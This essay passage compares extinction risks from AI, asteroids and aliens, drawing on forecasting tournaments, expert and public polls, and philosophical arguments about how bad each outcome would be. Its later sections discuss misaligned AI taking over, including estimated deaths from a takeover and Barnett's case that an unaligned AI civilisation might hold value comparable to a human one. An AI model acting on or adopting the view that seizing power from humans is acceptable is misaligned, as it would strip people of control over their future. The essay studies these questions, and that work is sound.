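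The median answer was 5 per cent when researchers were asked about AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in general, but 10 per cent when they were asked about the same outcome happening because people had failed to control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different researchers answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the gap suggests that many had no settled number in mind. For the next hundred years, the median was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to about 14 per cent.

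The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest survey, from May and June 2026. This survey is more useful for comparing risks because the institute asked a panel of AI experts about catastrophes from any cause as well as from AI. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The experts answered for a slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work by 2030.

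| Median expert | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk by 2100 | About 30% | 67% |

In the slow world, these experts attribute most of the catastrophic risk to something other than AI. Anyone who takes Todd's results seriously has reason to give more weight to the rapid world, where the experts attribute more of the risk to AI than to nuclear war, pandemics and all natural hazards combined. The experts who gave AI the largest share argued that it was becoming involved in every route to catastrophe. This reasoning could inflate AI's share, since a nuclear war caused partly by a faulty AI warning system might count as an AI catastrophe.

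Superforecasters thought AI would probably cause serious harm. They gave a 70 per cent chance that by 2050 it would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The experts gave 62 per cent.

Other surveys use "catastrophe" much more loosely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports on a study that questioned 272 experts about 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. According to MIT Sloan, five risks stayed above 10 per cent even if people took practical precautions, and the researchers warn against adding up the figures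 because the categories overlap.

Those numbers are not comparable with Ord's or the tournament's, because the world can recover from a $100 billion loss, which is about the damage from a bad hurricane season. The study is more useful for comparing AI risks with each other. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weaponisation as the most severe.

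### What people inside the companies say

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote on X that he thought AI had a greater than 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity within ten years. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, notes that this is over three times what the tournament's AI specialists gave for the whole century. The gap is wider over a more similar period, since those specialists gave 1.1 per cent by 2050, some fourteen years after Hubinger's decade ends.

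Hubinger's figure is a stronger claim than Ord's because it covers only extinction, while Ord's also includes survivors permanently losing control, and because it applies to a decade rather than a century. Most of the danger he has in mind presumably comes with the arrival of superintelligence, so his figure doesn't imply a 65 per cent chance over a century, as it would if the risk were the same in each of ten decades.

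Others have estimated the chances of vaguer outcomes. Anderson quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", and Elon Musk, who has put the chance of "annihilation" at 20 per cent. Amodei's phrase could cover anything from extinction to a long dictatorship, so his figure may not conflict with Hubinger's.

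People inside the companies see unreleased models and internal test results that outside forecasters don't. They also work in a small community that discusses these risks constantly, and people who already feared AI were more likely to go into alignment research. Financial incentives could bias their estimates in either direction, since a large danger would bring more funding to a researcher's field but might reduce the company's sales. Hubinger's estimate is a good reason to ask what he has seen, but it doesn't show what AI developers in general believe.

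### A health commission's list of 17 threats

In October 2026 *The Lancet* published a report by its Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of 37 experts. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) describes the commission's list of 17 threats. The commission thought two of them could cause human extinction by 2100: nuclear conflict followed by famine, and malicious AI, including the use of AI to make biological weapons.

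The other fifteen include air pollution, pandemics and smoking. The commission measured the threats in disability-adjusted life years, or years of healthy life lost to illness, disability and early death. According to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, each threat's score is the difference in years lost between a plausible best and a plausible worst future from 2025 to 2100. Obesity ranked highest, at about 23 billion years. The method favours threats that policy can change, so a severe danger that nobody could reduce would score zero.

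The commission's probabilities are not new support for ranking AI near the top. Anderson traces them to the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at about 0.4 per cent and specialists put it at 3 per cent. Treating the tournament and the commission as independent sources therefore counts the same 120 or so people twice. Their categories don't quite match either. The tournament's question covered extinction from AI of any kind, while the commission's heading is malicious use by people, which excludes a misaligned system that took over without anybody wanting it to.

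The commission accepted that asteroids and supervolcanoes could in theory cause extinction but left them out as too unlikely before 2100. According to Dockrill, it also left out mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules. Nobody has made any yet, and the commission thought it too early to put a number on the danger. That's a fair reason to leave it out, but it doesn't mean the danger is small. Aliens are also not among the 17.

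### How far to trust the numbers

Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are a poor match for existential risk, where feedback comes slowly and it's hard to find short-term events that reveal much about the long term. Forecasters usually get better by finding out when they were wrong, and superforecasters earned their title on questions that resolved within about two years.

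Even a perfect record of what happens by 2100 would barely separate the two groups. Suppose AI hasn't killed everyone by then. The superforecasters gave that outcome 99.62 per cent and the AI specialists gave it 97 per cent, so the evidence favours the superforecasters by a ratio of:

0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.027

Someone who had trusted both groups equally would end up placing 50.7 per cent of their trust in the superforecasters and 49.3 per cent in the specialists, though anyone can make this calculation only if AI has not killed everyone.

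Estimates of very small probabilities also depend heavily on how people are asked for them. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the tournament's future, explains that people usually treat a tiny chance as zero, but overestimate it when asked to think about it. In the organisers' survey of college graduates, the median estimate of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million when they changed how they asked, partly by giving examples of very unlikely events. The examples may have lowered the answers, and a percentage scale may have raised the earlier ones. Experts who had thought about the question for years were probably less easily swayed, but nobody had tested them in the same way.

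Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of 163 participants put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero, and 9 of 159 did so for natural hazards other than disease. Zero has to be wrong for natural hazards, because large asteroids and comets do hit the Earth. Such answers have little effect on medians, which is one reason to use them.

The results also depend on who takes part. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them have long considered AI one of the biggest dangers. The movement may have attracted experts who were already worried, or it may have persuaded them. Either way, a random sample of AI researchers might have been less worried. Grace and colleagues selected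 researchers by where they had published, and their median of 5 per cent was no lower than that of the tournament's experts. However, most of the researchers they contacted didn't reply, and their survey asked about a broader range of outcomes.

Part of the apparent disagreement arises because Ord counts any permanent loss of humanity's potential, whereas the tournament's AI questions were about deaths. If one AI takeover in ten killed everyone, a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction would imply a 3.8 per cent chance of takeover, and Ord's estimate would be less than three times the superforecasters'. The tournament didn't ask them about takeover directly, so they may not have thought this. But their extinction figures alone probably understate the risk they saw to humanity's future from AI.

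Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed how researchers estimate the probability of such dangers in *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards* (2020). They judged each method on its rigour, how well it handles uncertainty, whether researchers with little money can use it, and how useful it is for communication and policy. No method was best for every purpose. They were more critical of people in the field for repeating numbers from poor applications of a method when better ones were available. The 2008 survey was an informal show of hands at a conference, which is one of the weaker ways to collect expert opinion, yet writers were still citing it many years later. The tournament was a real improvement by the same standard, because participants had to explain their reasoning and face objections.

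### Thorstad's criticism of Ord

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the evidence behind Ord's figures, hazard by hazard, in a long series of blog posts called *Exaggerating the Risks*. He argues that the science comes nowhere near supporting a 1 in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe from climate change. He also thinks *The Precipice* offers far too little support for its 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics, given how many specialists doubt that a disease could kill everyone. Thorstad says the estimates tend to shrink wherever people can check them against good evidence, which makes him suspicious of the large ones that nobody can check.

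The tournament results give his suspicion some support. Ord's estimate is about 1.4 times the superforecasters' for nuclear war and 2.3 times theirs for natural hazards, but 26 times theirs for AI and 330 times theirs for engineered disease. The estimates are much closer for risks that can be judged from craters, eruptions or decades of research than for risks without such evidence. Ord and the superforecasters estimated somewhat different outcomes, which can explain some of the gap for AI but hardly a factor of 330 for engineered disease.

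Ord defends his numbers by saying he never offered them as measurements. He gives them because people interpret words like "unlikely" very differently, and a number gives readers something specific to disagree with. That's reasonable, but other people have since quoted 1 in 10 and 1 in 30 without his warnings, and putting the estimates in a table makes them look more certain than they are.

Another reply is that some evidence about engineered disease is deliberately kept private, because publishing a convincing route to extinction might help somebody follow it. After funders raised this concern, the tournament's organisers left engineered diseases out of the main event and asked about them only in a later survey. Secrecy may be wise, but readers who can't see the evidence have no reason to raise their estimate all the way to 1 in 30.

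The best reply to Thorstad is that his demand for evidence works well against a high estimate for natural hazards because a low figure can be estimated from humanity's long survival. There is no such record for AI, so rejecting Ord's 1 in 10 as unsupported doesn't make 1 in 10,000 any better supported. A critic who prefers the lower figure needs an argument for it too. Thorstad may well be right that Ord's estimates for the newest technologies are too high. But to show that the risk from AI is as low as the risk from natural hazards, he would have to show that even the superforecasters' much lower figure is nearly 90 times too high.

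## How the public ranks the threats

The expert surveys give no figure for alien invasion, but pollsters have for years listed it among possible causes of human extinction. Poll results differ, in large part because of how the question is asked. When people choose the most likely causes from a list, they rank an asteroid above AI, the reverse of the forecasters' order, and hardly anyone chooses aliens. When people rate each threat separately, more worry about AI than about an asteroid, and a quarter worry about aliens.

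### All three threats on one list

In September 2025, the polling company YouGov (2025) asked 1,101 American adults which threats were most likely to cause human extinction. They could choose up to three from a list of eleven. Nuclear war came first with 51 per cent, followed by climate change with 35 per cent and a pandemic with 26 per cent. A meteor or asteroid got 25 per cent, "robots / artificial intelligence" 12 per cent and an alien invasion 2 per cent.

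YouGov had already asked this question in Britain in 2016 and again in January 2022, for *Human extinction 2022* (2022). It had also asked it in the United States in August 2025 (YouGov, 2025), six weeks before the September survey.

| Survey | Nuclear war | Asteroid | AI | Alien invasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2016 | 38% | 26% | 5% | 2% |
| Britain, January 2022 | 43% | 25% | 7% | 2% |
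| US, August 2025 | 55% | 22% | 16% | 2% |
| US, September 2025 | 51% | 25% | 12% | 2% |

Asteroids ranked above AI in all four surveys, but the gap has been narrowing. In Britain, AI's share of responses had reached 17 per cent by mid-2023 (YouGov, 2023). *Likelihood of various human extinction events* (Field, 2025) records another British survey, of 2,225 people, from January 2025. About two-thirds of them chose nuclear war, according to Shawcroft's *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*, an article for the London branch of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. Voters for the right-wing party Reform UK thought an asteroid strike was more likely than climate change to end humanity.

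The fall in AI's share between August and September 2025 probably doesn't mean much. With samples of about 1,100 people, chance alone could produce a change of nearly four points. The extinction question also appeared in a different context, before a set of questions about AI in August and after ten questions about God, the Bible and whether the world was about to end in September. The September survey also came just after a prediction that the Rapture would happen on 23 September had failed.

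The 2 per cent for aliens is so low that it may not measure belief. A zombie apocalypse also got 2 per cent in September, and 3 per cent in August. Some people tick silly answers for fun or click without reading, and they could account for most of those who chose aliens.

YouGov's question also sets no time limit, which favours asteroids, because another giant impact is very likely in the long run. In 2022, YouGov found that 47 per cent of Britons expected humanity to last at least another 1,000 years. Someone taking that long view could sensibly choose an asteroid and still agree with the forecasters that AI is more dangerous this century.

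The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three most likely causes of extinction "in the next 100 years". It gave them no list, so nobody could choose an asteroid merely because the survey had reminded them of it. An open question like this measures which threats are already on people's minds, rather than which they find most plausible once they see the options. Extinction doesn't seem to be the first thing most people associate with AI. In 2023, 17 per cent of Britons told YouGov that their first thoughts about AI concerned its apocalyptic potential, while 52 per cent thought first of everyday matters such as jobs.

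### Rating each threat separately

In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 American adults about nine threats separately, so people could be concerned about as many as they liked. The table compares the share who were at least somewhat concerned about each threat with the share who chose that threat from the September 2025 list.

| Threat | Concerned, 2023 | Chose it from the list, 2025 | Second figure as a share of the first |
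|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or war | 66% | 51% | 77% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 26% | 49% |
| Climate change | 52% | 35% | 67% |
| AI | 46% | 12% | 26% |
| Asteroid | 37% | 25% | 68% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 2% | 8% |

The concern figures for all nine threats add up to 418 per cent, so the average person was concerned about roughly four of them. On the 2025 list, the average person chose only two. Somebody might be very concerned about nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, and a little concerned about AI and aliens. They would count as concerned about all five in the first kind of poll, but would have no choices left for AI or aliens in the second.

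The limit on choices doesn't explain the whole drop for aliens. If people had cut their lists from four threats to two at random, about 12 per cent would have chosen an alien invasion. Only 2 per cent did, which suggests that most people with aliens on their lists would have put them near the bottom. One in ten respondents in 2023 were at least somewhat concerned about every threat YouGov mentioned, and they alone could account for 10 of the 25 points for aliens. By "somewhat concerned", they may have meant little more than that the idea sounded bad.

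The two polls also asked different questions, one about concern and the other about likelihood. This can't explain the result for aliens, because YouGov also asked about likelihood in 2023, and 25 per cent thought an alien invasion at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. But it probably explains why AI and asteroids swapped places. In YouGov's ranking by likelihood, AI came third from last at 44 per cent, above only aliens and a worldwide inability to have children. That implies asteroids ranked above AI for likelihood, even though they ranked below it for concern.

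People may therefore have been more worried about AI while thinking an asteroid more likely to kill everyone in the end. These views are consistent, since AI could seem closer in time, or more frightening because people are building it and could stop. YouGov didn't ask for reasons, so these are guesses. The gap between perceived likelihood and concern was larger for an "act of God", which 62 per cent called a likely end for humanity but only 42 per cent were concerned about.

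Before naming any threat, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned. When it later asked about nuclear weapons causing this, the figure was 66 per cent. As in the survey of AI researchers, the figure was higher for a specific case than for the broader event that includes it, which YouGov calls an example of the conjunction fallacy. People can picture a specific cause more easily, so naming one raises their concern. This inflates the figures in a poll that asks about threats one by one, perhaps including the figure for aliens.

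Polls that ask whether the government should prepare for each threat give a third ranking. In Britain in 2023, 64 per cent of respondents wanted contingency plans for robots and AI, and 62 per cent wanted them for meteorites. Far more wanted plans for nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. In an Australian survey, YouGov found that only 4 per cent thought an alien invasion was one of the most likely causes of extinction, but 23 per cent wanted the government to have a plan for one. As with the questions about concern, respondents could support plans for every threat without choosing between them.

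### Polls about AI alone

Most of the recent polls cover only AI, and their results vary greatly. For comparison, the first two rows of the table come from polls in which people had to choose between threats.

| What Americans thought about AI | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The single likeliest cause of extinction | April 2023 | 4% |
| One of up to three likeliest causes | September 2025 | 12% |
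| Likely to make humanity extinct | May–June 2026 | 27% |
| Concerned that it will end the human race | November 2023 | 43% |
| Concerned that it could threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% |

The lowest figure comes from Rethink Priorities (2023), which let people name only one cause; 42 per cent chose nuclear war and 8 per cent chose a pandemic. The 27 per cent comes from a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted for the magazine The Argument and described in Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The 43 per cent comes from YouGov (2023), which repeated the question about AI it had asked in April.

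The highest figure comes from the pollster Quinnipiac (quoted in Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, November 2026). More than 90 per cent of Americans thought it important to establish guardrails for AI (International Business Times, *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival*, 2026). A Politico poll in the same month also found that most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). About two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026).

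Concern about AI rose over the three years, but the different wording of the questions probably accounts for a good part of the gap between 43 and 73 per cent. On the older question, about AI causing the end of humanity, 61 per cent of liberals and 44 per cent of conservatives were concerned in September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Even the more worried group was well short of 73 per cent. It is easier to agree that AI "could threaten" survival than that it "will cause" the end of the human race, since a threat may come to nothing.

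British polls show a similar spread. In one, YouGov found that 75 per cent of Britons were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, more than four times the share who had chosen AI from the list in 2023.

A poll that asks only about AI can't show how it ranks against an asteroid or an alien invasion. When YouGov asked about nine threats in April 2023, AI came fifth, with 46 per cent concerned. Quinnipiac's figure for AI in 2026 was 73 per cent, but the same question about nuclear weapons might have produced a higher one. Comparing that 73 per cent with the 37 per cent for asteroids in 2023 would mix up differences between the threats with differences in wording and in what was in the news. To rank threats, a pollster has to ask the same people about all of them in the same words.

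Broader wording can even lower the figure. In 2026, 41 per cent of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, according to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*. In 2023, 66 per cent had been concerned about nuclear weapons, which are a technology, but presumably few people think of them when they hear the word.

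People's answers change a great deal depending on whether they have to choose between threats, but other changes in wording seem to matter little. In its first AI poll, of 20,810 respondents in April 2023, YouGov mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity" shortly before asking about extinction. Critics said this could bias the answers. For the second poll, YouGov dropped that introduction, asked about other causes of extinction as well, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. In both polls, 46 per cent of respondents were concerned.

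Concern about AI is also a poor guide to how much people care about it as a political issue. In the survey for The Argument, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct but left it out of their top two. Of those who thought extinction likely, only about one in thirteen included AI. Jain concludes that almost nobody seems too concerned. But many of them may expect extinction to be far off, or think politicians can do nothing about it. Some may also have called it "likely" without much thought.

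When Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1 per cent, but the median was around 15 per cent, five times the median among AI specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament. People judge tiny probabilities poorly, so I would put little weight on the 15 per cent. I would put more on the same organisation's finding that only 4 per cent of people thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction.

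### Who worries, and when

Young people worry more about extinction. In April 2023, 60 per cent of American adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 per cent of those aged 65 and over. The gap was about as large for asteroids and aliens, but there was no gap for nuclear weapons or world war. Young adults were also more likely to think humanity would end within ten years, by 30 to 13 per cent.

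But when people in Britain chose from a list of threats in 2016, only 11 per cent of the youngest group chose a meteor strike, compared with 27 to 32 per cent of older groups. Young people can be more worried about asteroids than their grandparents and still be less likely to choose them, if they are also more worried about climate change and most other things. Rating each threat separately partly measures how anxious somebody is in general. The list removes much of that effect, because an anxious person gets no more choices than a calm one.

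However, age differences on the list are unreliable in small samples. In August 2025, Americans under 30 put AI above asteroids by 21 to 13 per cent, but in September they put asteroids above AI by 22 to 11 per cent. Only about 290 people under 30 answered each time, and young Americans probably did not change their minds so completely in six weeks.

Experience with AI doesn't seem to reassure people. In 2023, 63 per cent of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. Age probably explains part of this gap, since young people both use AI more and worry more. But people who used AI often were hardly more concerned about nuclear weapons than those who never used it, so they weren't simply more worried about everything.

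In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned about AI ending humanity, at 42 and 45 per cent. By September 2026, the liberal figure had risen by 19 points, while the conservative figure had barely changed. Climate change had divided people politically much more sharply for years. On the September 2025 list, 59 per cent of Democrats chose it, compared with 11 per cent of Republicans.

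News can change the ranking within weeks. In January 2022, 43 per cent of Britons chose nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction. When YouGov asked again after Russia invaded Ukraine, 61 per cent did, while the figures for every other cause stayed about the same. Between February 2022 and mid-2023, the share of Britons choosing AI rose by ten points, and no other threat on the list gained. During that period, ChatGPT was launched and leading AI researchers published a statement comparing the danger of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

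Covid-19 had much less effect. The share of Britons who chose a pandemic went from 27 per cent in 2016 to 30 per cent in January 2022, a change within the margin of error, although support for pandemic planning rose by 11 points. After living through a pandemic that came nowhere near killing everyone, people may have concluded that governments should prepare better but that disease probably won't wipe us out, which would be sensible. It was also reasonable to worry more about nuclear war after the invasion of Ukraine, which did raise the risk, but an 18-point jump in a few weeks suggests that headlines affect which threats people think of first.

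The 2025 American lists came before the September 2026 warnings about AI, so AI may rank higher now. There has been no similar run of alarming news about asteroids or aliens.

### What people mean by the end of the world

People who tell a pollster that the world will end may expect different things to happen. *End of world beliefs are common* (2026), by the psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues, found that some participants meant human extinction, while others meant the collapse of civilisation, the destruction of the planet, or a transformation that would lead to a better world. According to DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), the researchers ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, then a main study of 1,409 people from several religious groups or with no religion.

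The researchers measured how soon people expected the end of the world, whether they thought humans or a divine or cosmic force would cause it, how much control they felt they had, and whether they thought it would be good or bad. They also asked about five groups of global risks: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological (including AI). About one in three Americans expected the world to end in their lifetime. These people saw the risks as more severe than others did and were more willing to make sacrifices to prevent them. People who thought the end was in God's hands were less willing.

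Many people in 2023 thought an act of God likely without being concerned about it, perhaps partly because those who expect a divine plan to end well have less reason to fear it. In YouGov's September 2025 survey, 46 per cent thought the end of the world predicted in the Book of Revelation would happen, but only 14 per cent chose a religious apocalypse as a likely cause of human extinction. Many believers presumably don't regard the Last Judgement as extinction, since they expect the faithful to live on.

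Billet's study can't show that apocalyptic beliefs cause people to fear AI, because the researchers only measured both. Fear of AI might equally lead someone to conclude that the end is near. The study also can't rank the three threats, since neither asteroids nor aliens had their own group. Its main lesson for the polls is that two people who give the same answer may expect very different things, and that only some respondents mean the death of every human being.

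### Whether people think extinction is uniquely bad

Even people who do mean extinction may not think of it as much worse than a disaster that leaves survivors. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with 2,507 people from Britain and the United States. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which people compare three outcomes:

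1. There is no catastrophe.
2. A catastrophe kills 80 per cent of the world's population.
3. A catastrophe kills everyone.

Nearly everyone agrees that the third outcome, extinction, is the worst. The researchers asked participants whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Anyone who thinks extinction is uniquely bad should choose the difference between the second and third, because only extinction rules out recovery. Most participants chose the difference between the first and second.

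They were right if only deaths count, because in a world of eight billion people the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second kills the remaining 1.6 billion. To test whether participants were focusing on these deaths, the researchers varied the scenario. More people found extinction uniquely bad when it happened to zebras, or when a catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. Reminding participants of the long-term consequences also raised the share, and most found extinction uniquely bad when it meant losing a future much better than the present. People evidently can care about losing the future, but they don't usually think of it when a scenario begins with billions of deaths.

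If the same is true of people answering polls, they may not clearly distinguish "human extinction" from "a catastrophe that kills billions". That would help explain why nuclear war comes first on every list. Superforecasters also think nuclear war is more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, so the public's ranking of the two looks less mistaken if many people had that kind of disaster in mind.

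A focus on deaths could also lead people to overlook an AI takeover in which nobody dies. YouGov asks only about extinction in its lists, so respondents can't indicate that their main fear is permanent disempowerment by AI, or an alien conquest that leaves people alive.

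## How bad each outcome would be, and how that changes the ranking

Forecasts and polls mostly measure how likely people think each threat is. A ranking by expected loss also depends on how bad each outcome would be, and people who agree on every probability may still disagree about that.

### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was very much greater than the difference between the first and second, because Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. He expected most people to see the first difference as greater, as most participants in the later surveys did.

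With eight billion people alive, the war that leaves survivors kills 7.92 billion, and killing everyone adds only 80 million deaths. But those 80 million could have had descendants. If humanity lasted another million years, about as long as a typical human-like species lasts, with eight billion people alive at any time and each living 80 years, another 100 trillion people would be born, or 12,500 for every person alive now.

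Parfit's argument depends on the survivors recovering. If they had only an even chance of rebuilding, the war they survived would already have destroyed half the expected future, and the two differences would be about the same size. The argument also depends on counting people who don't exist yet. Some philosophers think that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and that never being born isn't bad for anyone. On their view, extinction is terrible because eight billion people die, and it is about 1 per cent worse than a war that kills all but 80 million.

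Other people value human self-government for its own sake. They could consider a bloodless AI takeover almost as bad as extinction, because humanity would permanently lose control of its future either way.

| What someone values most | War that kills 99% | War that kills everyone | Bloodless AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | Almost as bad as extinction | Worst | Could be mild |
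| Future people | Depends on recovery | Loses nearly everything | Depends on how many people live, and how well |
| Human self-government | Survivors could restore it | Lost for good | Lost for good |

Whether a loss is permanent can matter more than how bad it is at first. Suppose humanity has a million years left, and AI systems rule for the first thousand before people regain control. Even if those thousand years were worth nothing, humanity would have lost only a thousandth of its future. Sienicki and Sienicki add that recovering from a collapse requires rebuilding only enough capacity for a viable human future, not today's institutions or technology.

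### What each catastrophe leaves behind

An asteroid could kill every human and leave plenty of other life. *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) introduces an interview about what people could leave behind to help an intelligent species that evolved many millions of years after us. Such a species would have time to evolve, since Earth has about a billion years left for complex life and it took only 66 million to get from the last dinosaurs to people. But animals lived on Earth for more than 500 million years before any of them built a civilisation, so a second one may be very unlikely. An impact that killed every human would probably kill the other great apes too.

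After an alien conquest, Earth would already have a living civilisation, though not ours. Nate Soares (2022), in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, guesses that a randomly chosen alien species would do far better with the universe than the AI people are likely to build by default. He is less sure how aliens would compare with humans who never built superintelligence, but thinks they could plausibly do much worse. One reason to prefer aliens to AI is that evolution shaped them as it shaped us, so they might also care about something like children or friends. A reason to prefer AI is that, unlike aliens, it learns from human writing.

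Whether an AI civilisation would be worth anything is harder to judge. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that people shouldn't assume it would be. He thought an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising something like profit was just as realistic as the optimists' picture of our "children" doing so and making some strange kind of art (quoted in Barnett, 2024, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*). Christiano also warned against confusing whether an AI system deserves kind treatment with whether it would be good to hand it the universe.

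However, he didn't think every misaligned AI would be worthless. He roughly guessed that AI systems flourishing in their own way might recover a quarter of the value people lose by failing to align them, but said more thought could change that figure to zero or to above 90 per cent.

Barnett is more sympathetic to misaligned AI. He argues that a being can get real satisfaction from a pointless goal, as people do from luxury watches, so even a civilisation devoted to making paperclips might contain happy minds. Consciousness doesn't seem rare to him, since octopuses and humans are probably both conscious even though their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm. He also doubts that people would do much better with the universe, since few of them want to fill it with happy beings. He expects them to spend most of their resources on themselves and their families. He considers the value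 of aligning AI unclear, and perhaps close to zero, under total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing whatever their species.

A critical reply posted under Barnett's essay argues that nearly all the value would come from whoever set out to create good lives, and very little from minds that happened to be conscious while doing economic work. It says that even if only a tenth of people wanted to create good lives, they could buy most of the computing power cheaply from people who would rather own land or pretty stars. This is a good answer to the claim that people would spend everything on themselves. It doesn't settle whether AI systems would also set out to create good lives, and Barnett thinks they might, because they would have learned about morality from us.

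It helps to put these disagreements into one formula. Let the future under human control be worth 1. Let a be the share of that value that remains after a natural hazard kills everyone, and m the share that remains after an AI takeover. The badness of takeover relative to natural extinction is then:

w = (1 − m) / (1 − a)

If nothing of value follows either catastrophe, w is 1. With Christiano's guess of a quarter for m, and nothing evolving after an asteroid, w is 0.75. If Barnett is right that AI systems might do about as well as people, w is close to zero for a total utilitarian, and it could be negative if AI systems did better.

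### If aliens would use what we left

The value of a also depends on whether alien civilizations exist. *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* argues that if humanity never spread into space, aliens would eventually take at least 84 per cent of the resources we would have used. The calculation relies on evidential decision theory, which many philosophers reject. In that theory, people treat their own choices as evidence about what similar beings elsewhere will choose.

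Suppose the 84 per cent figure is right, and aliens would do 90 per cent as much good with those resources as people would. Then a is 0.84 × 0.9, or about 0.76, and an asteroid that killed everyone would destroy about a quarter of the value. But an AI that spread through space would take those resources from the aliens too. If it created nothing of value, m would be zero and w would be about 4. Aliens would make human extinction less of a loss, and AI takeover worse by comparison.

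Similarly, another species on Earth might build a civilisation after an asteroid wiped out humanity, but an AI that kept control would probably never let that happen.

All of this assumes that alien lives can make up for lost human ones. Someone who cares about humanity in particular will set a to zero however many aliens there are, and so will anyone who thinks there are none.

### How many people a takeover would kill

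People who care mainly about those alive today need an estimate of deaths. Ryan Greenblatt gave one in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he described as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He guessed that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, about half of the people alive would die on average, with a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. He also counts as deaths cases where someone's mind is changed without their consent, so drastically that they would consider it as bad as dying.

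In Greenblatt's account, industrial growth causes most of the deaths. AI systems that built factories and power plants as fast as they could might boil the oceans or take the planet apart for materials. But he thinks sparing people would probably delay this expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually reach. So even a slight preference for keeping people alive might save them.

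He gives an 85 per cent chance that AI systems would have such a preference, and a 20 per cent chance that it wouldn't be enough to protect people, perhaps because rival systems were racing each other. That leaves people protected in about 70 per cent of cases. After some adjustments, including for AI systems that care about people a great deal, he arrives at a 15 per cent chance that industrial growth kills everyone.

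AI systems might also kill people to win or keep power, or because training had left them with some strange aim concerning humans. Greenblatt thinks these two dangers raise the total chance of extinction to roughly 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

The result depends heavily on Greenblatt's 85 per cent estimate, which he bases partly on the possibility that AI systems might later trade with aliens who wanted humans kept alive. A commenter found this and his other reasons unconvincing, and gave at most a 10 to 15 per cent chance that AI systems would care even a little. Using the commenter's figure, a slight preference would protect people only about 10 per cent of the time, and extinction would be by far the most likely result of a takeover.

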